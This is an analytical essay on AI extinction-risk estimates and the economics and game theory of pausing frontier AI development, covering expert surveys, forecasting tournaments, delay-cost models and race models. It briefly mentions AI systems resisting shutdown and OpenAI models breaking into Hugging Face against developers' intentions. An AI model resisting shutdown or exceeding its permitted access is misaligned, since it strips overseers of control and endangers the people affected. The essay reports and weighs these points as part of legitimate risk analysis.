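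AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general question the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

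The median had doubled in a year, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, had already answered 10% or more. Once that share passes half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%, even if few people have changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, got much lower numbers from a different kind of respondent. Its 2022 tournament included 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range predictions, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They debated for months and could earn money for persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills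 more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The debate did little to narrow the gap between the groups' forecasts.

To find out why, the institute then recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity in that time, such as by causing a major fall in population, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm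 would come and how extreme it would be, rather than whether AI is dangerous at all.

In its 2026 panel, between 19 May and 10 June, the institute asked about two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years:

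| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. This supports the premise that more time reduces the danger. But the eight-point gap by 2100 does not measure what a pause would achieve. Progress in the slow scenario may be slow because of a technical obstacle, whereas a deliberate pause could end in the sudden jump that critics fear.

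### From "experts say" to "the risk is"

During the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told Judge Gonzalez Rogers that the extinction scenarios were "real risks". She replied, "I believe you may believe that." Molo answered that many experts around the world shared that opinion, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. The experts' opinion is evidence of a real risk only to the extent that they know something relevant to it.

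AI Impacts describes experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable, and notes that they differ so widely that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average. Experts also disagree about events whose outcomes can eventually be checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that when forecasters asked experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter gave 81% and another quarter only 30%.

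A p(doom) figure also depends on who is asked. People who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a question very close to the one AI Impacts used. In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published videos in which twelve current and former lab employees spoke about the danger. The organisers found them through their own contacts and concede that they are not representative, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Specialist panels have a similar problem. Of the 272 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 269 had spent at least two years working on AI risk, and only nine worked for a frontier AI company.

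Selection bias can also lower the figure. People who choose a career in AI may be unusually hopeful about it. Frontier companies publish less at academic venues than they used to, so the AI Impacts sample probably includes too few people who see the newest systems. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by not mentioning risk in its invitation and by paying respondents about $50 so that people without strong views would take part.

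AI Impacts also checked whether worried researchers had inflated the result. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% in 2023, the same as everyone else. This is evidence against such inflation, but it also suggests that the answers of those who had thought more about the question may owe little to what they had learned.

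Experts also read one another's work, so a hundred similar answers amount to fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Similarly, when researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the typical answer was about 10%. Models learn from human writing, including many articles that quote that number, so their agreement probably adds nothing to what people had already said.

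The surveys show that concern is common among people who build AI, which refutes the old claim that nobody serious in the field is worried, but they don't establish that the risk is 10%. Even the popular summary "researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" overstates the results, because the question includes disempowerment, and AI Impacts sees some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction.

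### Can anyone estimate it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, or derive it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they track an asteroid. AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a theory that predicts when it would. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government that imposes burdensome restrictions can justify them to its citizens by pointing to some forecasters' intuitions.

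A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their p(doom) is accurate. Superforecasters earn their reputation by predicting events that happen often enough to score. If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe were 3%, there would still be a 74% chance of getting through ten years without one, and someone who had put the risk at 0.01% would seem to have been right. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes the related objection that predictions of extinction cannot be falsified. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told Scripps News.

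Khlaaf's standard would rule out most probabilities for one-off events, including useful ones, because a single outcome cannot prove a 10% forecast wrong. Forecasters can still test the beliefs behind a figure, such as the belief that AI systems will resist being shut down. But the institute's study of worried and sceptical forecasters suggests such tests will settle little before 2030.

The wording of the question is a more serious problem. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that a person who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to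 give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair point about the median, but it doesn't explain why the examples had such an enormous effect.

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, declined to put a number on the chance of extinction, telling Fortune (2026) that it is "not zero" and that anything more would be "just me guessing". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

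The usual reply, which AI Impacts also makes, is that governments cannot avoid guessing. Whether a government regulates AI or leaves it alone, it is betting on some view of the future. Ibrahim signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so she must have judged the risk large enough to deserve priority. The reply is right that refusing to name a probability doesn't make a decision neutral, but the guesses are no better for being unavoidable. AI Impacts says they should often prompt more careful analysis rather than action on the exact numbers.

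A decision may not require an exact number. If slowing down is worthwhile at any risk above 1%, it is worthwhile whether the true figure is 5% or 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This approach works well for measures with small downsides, such as better monitoring. A long pause has large downsides, and the range from 0.12% to 20% may well include the risk level below which they outweigh the benefits.

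The decision depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk, which even a perfectly accurate p(doom) doesn't measure. If *p*₀ is the risk without a slowdown, *p*₁ is the risk with one and *H* is the harm, the benefit of a slowdown is (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H*, and the slowdown is worthwhile if that benefit outweighs its drawbacks. Someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk from 50% to 49.9% has less reason to support it than someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 5% to 3%, because the second reduction is 20 times larger. This may help explain why the researchers in the 2024 survey gave such high figures and still split almost evenly on speed. Asked what global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

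### Russell's acceptable-risk argument

Stuart Russell responds to the uncertainty by asking how much risk people would accept, and then whether anyone has shown that the risk from AI is below that level. He described this approach in a deposition on 2 December 2025, before the Musk trial, in which a lawyer asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the exchange.

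Russell replied that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He thought people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He admitted that he didn't know where the widely quoted estimates came from, and thought the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% was a best guess. But he said that Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Hassabis and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai all give figures in roughly that range, and that nothing they say suggests the true risk is anywhere near 1 in 100 million.

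Russell's argument would still hold if the risk estimates were far too high. A risk of 1% a year is a million times his limit. Even the sceptics' figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, 0.12% by 2100, works out at about 1 in 64,000 a year, or some 1,500 times the limit. On this view, even if OpenAI's lawyer showed that "1 to 3%" has no scientific basis, he would still need grounds for thinking that the risk is tiny to answer Russell.

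Only the result of the "1 in X" experiment could put the estimates below the limit. Dividing 5% by a million gives a total risk of 1 in 20 million. Spread over a century, that is 1 in 2 billion a year, far below the limit of 1 in 100 million a year. But nobody has shown that answers given in that format are more accurate. If both formats are unreliable, the estimates can't be used to prove that the risk is too high. Russell's argument then depends on developers having to prove that the risk is low enough, and people who reject that burden of proof can reject his conclusion.

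Russell's limit is also open to question. With 8.3 billion people alive, a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million that everyone dies amounts to an average of 83 deaths a year. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, and societies accept this because they value transport. To defend such a strict limit, Russell needs a further reason, such as the loss of all future generations or most people never having agreed to take the risk. He would also have to explain why AI's benefits don't justify a higher limit, as the benefits of cars do.

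It would be almost impossible to verify that a system meets a limit of 1 in 100 million. Russell says in the same deposition that putting a percentage on the risk is "very difficult", partly because nobody understands how these systems work. If developers had to meet his limit before going further, they would have to stop until people understood the systems, however long that took. This position is coherent, but it would require much more than a six-month pause.

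### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If an outcome is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else in a calculation. If human survival would allow 10¹⁶ people to live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average, and almost any restriction on AI would seem justified. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an astronomical reward. However unlikely the man thinks this is, the mugger can promise enough to make handing over the wallet look rational.

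This kind of arithmetic can justify any policy, including the opposite one. An enthusiast could claim that faster AI cuts the chance of an extinction-level pandemic by two in a trillion, and the same calculation would then justify speeding up AI. Nobody can estimate risks finely enough to distinguish one in a trillion from two in a trillion, so the answer depends entirely on invented numbers.

Most advocates of slowing don't rely on a very low probability of a vast harm. They think the risk is several per cent or more, and a 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 83 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. The worry applies to people who accept a very low estimate and still demand a halt because the stakes are so vast. It also applies to Russell's limit, but not to his claim that the experts' figures are alarming, because they would be alarming even under a much looser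 limit.

### One figure, two uses

Hubinger published his estimate in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. People who wanted a slowdown quickly began citing the figure. Common Dreams ran it alongside a poll in which 68% of likely voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The comparison shows why the figure frightens people, but Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not an engineering estimate. Axios also notes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

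Others used the same number against Coxon. Some called the post a blunder, according to Axios, and others saw "fear marketing" by a company weeks away from a stock-market listing. Their suspicion was that investors might pay more for a product so powerful that it might end the world. Coxon had anticipated the charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in the post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, and he added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in public. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind instead told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

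Both sides used p(doom) figures in court before the judge excluded testimony on extinction. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Russell's 1 to 3% figure might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed, and avoided defending any particular number. OpenAI's objection was consistent with Altman's signature on the 2023 statement, since a person can think that reducing the risk of extinction deserves priority and also that nobody can put a percentage on that risk.

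Readers can't tell from a p(doom) figure alone whether the person quoting it is sincere, because a worried researcher and a marketer could both say 10%. But marketing is a poor explanation for the figures as a whole. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 10% in December 2024. Their invitation to the survey did not mention risk, and most of them had no stake in Anthropic's listing.

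## What does delay cost?

A slowdown that makes catastrophe less likely can still do more harm than good, because delay harms people too. If advanced AI will one day cure diseases, some people will die because a pause delayed the cures. A temporary halt might also become permanent, or give too much power to whoever enforces it.

### Benefits that arrive later

The largest loss from delay could be medical. Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, and expects superintelligence to bring cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing. His models assume that death rates drop as soon as a superintelligence is successfully launched. The drop might be gradual, but that wouldn't reduce the loss from delay. If AI takes twenty years to reach its full effect and arrives a year late, every stage of the improvement comes a year late, and the total loss is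 still a full year of saved lives. The loss is smaller only if hospitals or regulators would have held up the treatments anyway.

Delay reduces income in a similar way. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) considers a fast case in which AI raises the growth of living standards from 2% a year to 10%. If that growth started a year later, people would be about 7% poorer at every later date for as long as the faster growth lasted (1.02 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.93). *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) cites a US forecast whose low end is 0.6 percentage points of extra annual growth, in which case a year's delay would leave people about 0.6% poorer. Subscribers claim in the antitrust suit of September 2026 that customers also lose better products.

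A pause on frontier models delays only the benefits that depend on them. People can still use existing systems, such as specialised ones for drug discovery.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a slowdown delays a life-saving technology by one year but also makes human extinction less likely. For illustration, suppose also that 62 million people die each year and that only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, each equally. If the technology would prevent a share *s* of deaths, the slowdown is expected to save as many lives as it loses when it lowers the probability of extinction by *s* × 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion.

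If a technology would prevent a tenth of deaths, delaying it would lead to 6.2 million more deaths, and the delay would have to reduce catastrophic risk by about 0.08 percentage points to break even. If the technology would prevent all deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.76 points.

For someone who puts the risk at 10%, removing a tenth of that risk would therefore be more than enough to justify a year's delay, even in the second case. For someone who puts it at 0.12%, like the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the delay would have to remove nearly two-thirds of the risk in the first case, and even removing all of it would not be enough in the second.

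A much smaller reduction in risk would justify a short delay. In Lifland's model, postponing one training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If the benefits of AI also arrive three days later, at most 510,000 people who might have lived would die, and the break-even reduction in risk is about 0.006 percentage points. The postponement would also achieve little, because it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

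The calculation leaves out how many years each person loses. If preventing a death gives an old patient ten more years, while extinction takes an average of forty years from each person, the 0.76 points shrink to about 0.19. The calculation also omits illness and poverty that don't kill, AI disasters short of extinction, other dangers that AI might remove, and everyone not yet born.

### Halts that outlast their purpose

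Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent. The people who decide are usually neither very old nor very ill, so they personally gain from waiting. When the agreed date arrives, a new group in the same position may extend the delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion. Safety halts do sometimes last, as the US ban on strep A vaccine trials did for about thirty years.

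Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters if the lost benefits are large enough. Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If it were never built, they would lose 1,360 of those 1,400 years, which is nearly as bad as extinction. On that assumption, a 1% chance that a pause becomes permanent is as bad as a 0.97-percentage-point increase in extinction risk, and worse than the year's delay itself. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the equivalent increase is about 0.33 points.

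A strict halt also requires people to inspect data centres, punish violations and grant exemptions. Bostrom fears that an exemption for national security would move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup, and that worldwide enforcement could lead to the kind of tyranny Belrose describes. If a leading developer instead uses its own lead to take extra precautions, nobody has to enforce the pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up. Nobody can confidently express the danger of concentrated power as a number of lives. That danger also exists without a halt, since whoever first controlled a superintelligence would have enormous power.

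### Growth against extinction

In Jones's first model, a society chooses how long to run an AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is no greater than *g*, where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 and annual consumption to be about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6.

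If growth is 10% and the risk is 1% a year, society should continue until *v* reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, the limit is 5. Because *v* is already 6, society should never start in that case. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

How long *v* takes to reach 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when it is 57% richer and has run a total extinction risk of 4%.

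In the second model, society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk that is worth taking:

| What AI brings | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
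| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If *γ*, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or more, which Jones finds more plausible for such choices, even infinite wealth alone justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a much larger risk because it directly offsets the danger of dying. The economic case for hurrying therefore depends mostly on medical gains.

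Jones leaves out the time that a slowdown is supposed to provide for making AI safer. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling and only then apply his limits. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds safety progress to the model. In 2025, Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that for some settings the best choice is to pause.

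### Learning before adopting

Acemoglu and Lensman model how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may reveal that the new technology does serious harm. The harm would be proportional to how powerful the technology had become, and some sectors would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

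In their example, the chance of disaster starts at 20%. They doubled a survey's median estimate of existential risk, about 10%, to cover lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology then cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one has fallen to about 8%. The best policy is to begin with the sectors where the harm would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

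Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to spread it more slowly. A faster-improving technology does more damage if it proves harmful, and its distant benefits are so large that losing the first few years of them matters little. When the possible harm is small compared with the output, faster improvement is instead a reason to spread the technology sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. They would tax its use or temporarily bar the most dangerous sectors from using it. The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability after the fact works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability can't work against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

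This model is a stronger argument for adopting AI slowly than for developing it slowly. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. If they learn mainly from use, as Belrose argues about alignment research, they will learn less by waiting.

### The risky operation

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. He first treats the choice as now or never, with a life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it succeeds. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone, so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If success adds only 20 years of life, the limit is 33%.

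Few people would accept all the implications of this formula. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the formula implies that it would be right to kill 97% of people at once so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years.

He next allows humanity to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

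where *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. With a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, eight months if it starts at 20%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

The eight-month figure depends heavily on a simplification. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die every year, or about 205 million, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than Bostrom's model implies. Using the real rate of 0.76% lengthens the wait to about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but the answer is still much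 closer to ten years than to eight months. With an initial risk of 5%, the formula still gives no wait.

Bostrom favors a short pause late in development because he assumes safety research will progress fastest soon after AGI exists. In one scenario, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%. It is reasonable to assume that progress will slow, but nobody has measured these rates.

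### Whose lives count

Bostrom's 2026 calculations count only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and reached nearly the opposite answer. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of it, and would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A one-year delay would break even if it reduced the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

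Delay carries its own risk, because other dangers continue in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from AI with other extinction risks that a superintelligence could remove. In the model, launching makes sense once another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by less than those other risks add in that year. If nuclear war and similar dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

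In Jones's model, concern for the future can favour taking more risk. When he gives future people more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to about 91%, even if *γ* is 3. Longer lives mean more people alive in every later generation, and a utilitarian who adds up their well-being will accept a high risk for their sake. But the model assumes that society must adopt AI now or never have it. A society that could have the same long lives a few decades later, at a lower risk, would lose almost nothing by waiting.

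One commenter on Bostrom's paper objects that any earlier generation that held the person-affecting view would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replies that he does not regard the view as a complete ethics, only as one possible part of a sounder one.

Other people reject this kind of arithmetic altogether because they think nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their consent, however good the odds, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient. Bostrom answers that the patient makes the final decision and the calculation only informs it. But a single decision about when to launch would apply to billions of people with different interests. Bostrom himself says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

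If building superintelligence required everyone's consent, one person could block it forever, and the same rule would forbid cars. A vote or broad public support is a more workable standard, and the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for something similar. Patients who die waiting for a cure haven't consented to the delay either. The usual reply is that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them. That supports a company's decision to hold back its own model, but it is less convincing when a government stops others from developing a cure.

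### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, and many of them deny that failing to rescue people is any better than killing them. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder.

He is right that these deaths are easy to overlook, because nobody can name the patients whom a delayed drug would have saved. But people also die if haste causes a catastrophe, and adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction would kill more people on average than a year's delay. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen avoids this problem by calling the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error because, he argues, AI is not alive and has no goals. If there were no risk,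 delay would only do harm, but a system doesn't need to be alive to act against its developers' intentions, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Bostrom's paper is more useful to accelerationists because it argues for speed even if the danger is real. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised it in *Import AI 445* (2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström also reads it as accelerationist and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

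Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he wants developers to be ready to slow down just before full deployment. A company can do that alone only if it is far enough ahead of its competitors, and he estimates that the current leader is no more than a few months ahead.

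## Does slowing down help if competitors keep going?

A developer that slows down alone can lose its lead to a rival that worries less about the danger and takes fewer precautions. The rival then builds the dangerous system almost as soon as the first developer would have. This problem applies to Bostrom's late pause and to any single company's promise to hold back a model.

### Racing to the Precipice

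*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

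Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

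Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *μ* is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by being the most capable team possible instead of the least. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
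|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. But adding teams does not raise the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

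In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between teams. Above that level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the winner's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Openness about progress could therefore make a race more dangerous without an agreement, although Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

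The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't estimates for real companies. The model has one winner and one round of choices. It also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead puts the risk on the developer that skipped the precautions. That fits a faulty product better than a loss of control that would harm everyone.

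### Two companies and one prize

A smaller example shows how much the outcome depends on what the competitors believe. Two companies compete for a prize worth 10. They split it equally if both continue at full speed or both slow down. If only one slows down, the other takes the whole prize. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if both continue at full speed, 12% if one slows down and 5% if both do. Each company's expected result is its share of the prize minus the chance of catastrophe times the loss it assigns to a catastrophe. If both continue at full speed and each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 20, each has an expected result of 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 1.

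| | Catastrophe counts as −20 | Catastrophe counts as −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go on | 1 each | −15 each |
| One goes on alone | 7.6 for that company, −2.4 for the other | −2 for that company, −12 for the other |
| Both slow | 4 each | 0 each |

With a loss of 20, a company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 by continuing and −2.4 by slowing. If the rival slows, the company gets 7.6 by continuing and 4 by slowing. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

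With a loss of 100, slowing always pays, because −12 is better than −15 and 0 is better than −2. The prize and the odds are the same as before, and only the companies' view of a catastrophe has changed. The structure of the race therefore depends on what the parties believe is at stake. (Between about 62.5 and 71.4, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other.)

A developer that gives enough weight to a catastrophe has a selfish reason to slow down even if its rival doesn't. This is awkward for developers who warn of extinction and also say that competition prevents them from slowing down alone. The two statements are consistent only if the developer also thinks that the prize for winning is enormous, or that its own restraint would barely change the risk.

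*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players go on "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The example produces a similar result if the chance of catastrophe stays at 20% when only one company slows. A company that slows alone then gives up half the prize without making anyone safer, however large the catastrophe. But with a loss of 100, a company whose rival has already slowed still prefers to slow, since it gets 0 by slowing and −10 by going on. Both going on and both slowing are then stable, and each company mainly needs to be sure that the other will slow. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would go on even if it trusted its rival to slow, so an agreement also needs penalties.

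Competitors may also disagree about the danger. If one company values a catastrophe at −100 and the other at −20, the more worried company slows down and the other wins the whole prize. An agreement that both slow down would improve the more worried company's result by 12 and worsen the other's by only 3.6, so the more worried company could pay its rival to agree and still be better off. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology or merging, which would also reduce enmity between the companies, but competition law may forbid such deals.

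Some researchers think governments misjudge whether racing serves their interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country harms its own interests by racing, because haste increases the danger, the winner may gain less than people expect, and racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments concern what governments should believe, but a government that sees much less danger than these researchers do will still race.

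### How much of a lead is there to spend?

A leader can slow down without being overtaken until its lead runs out. If a rival is seven months behind and keeps its pace, the leader can stop for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen. Either way, it reaches the next level of capability seven months later than it otherwise would, so the length of the lead limits how much time a slowdown can add.

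Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. ChinaTalk cites Epoch's estimate that Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, and adds roughly two months because Epoch counts from public release and US labs often keep their best models internal for months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than "a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

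Anthropic's six-week postponement is about a third of a four-month lead and a fifth of a seven-month one. It probably shortens the lead by much less than that, since Anthropic's other research continues. The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be harder to fit within either lead. Lifland's model predicts a delay of up to five months, which could erase a four-month lead if competitors didn't wait too.

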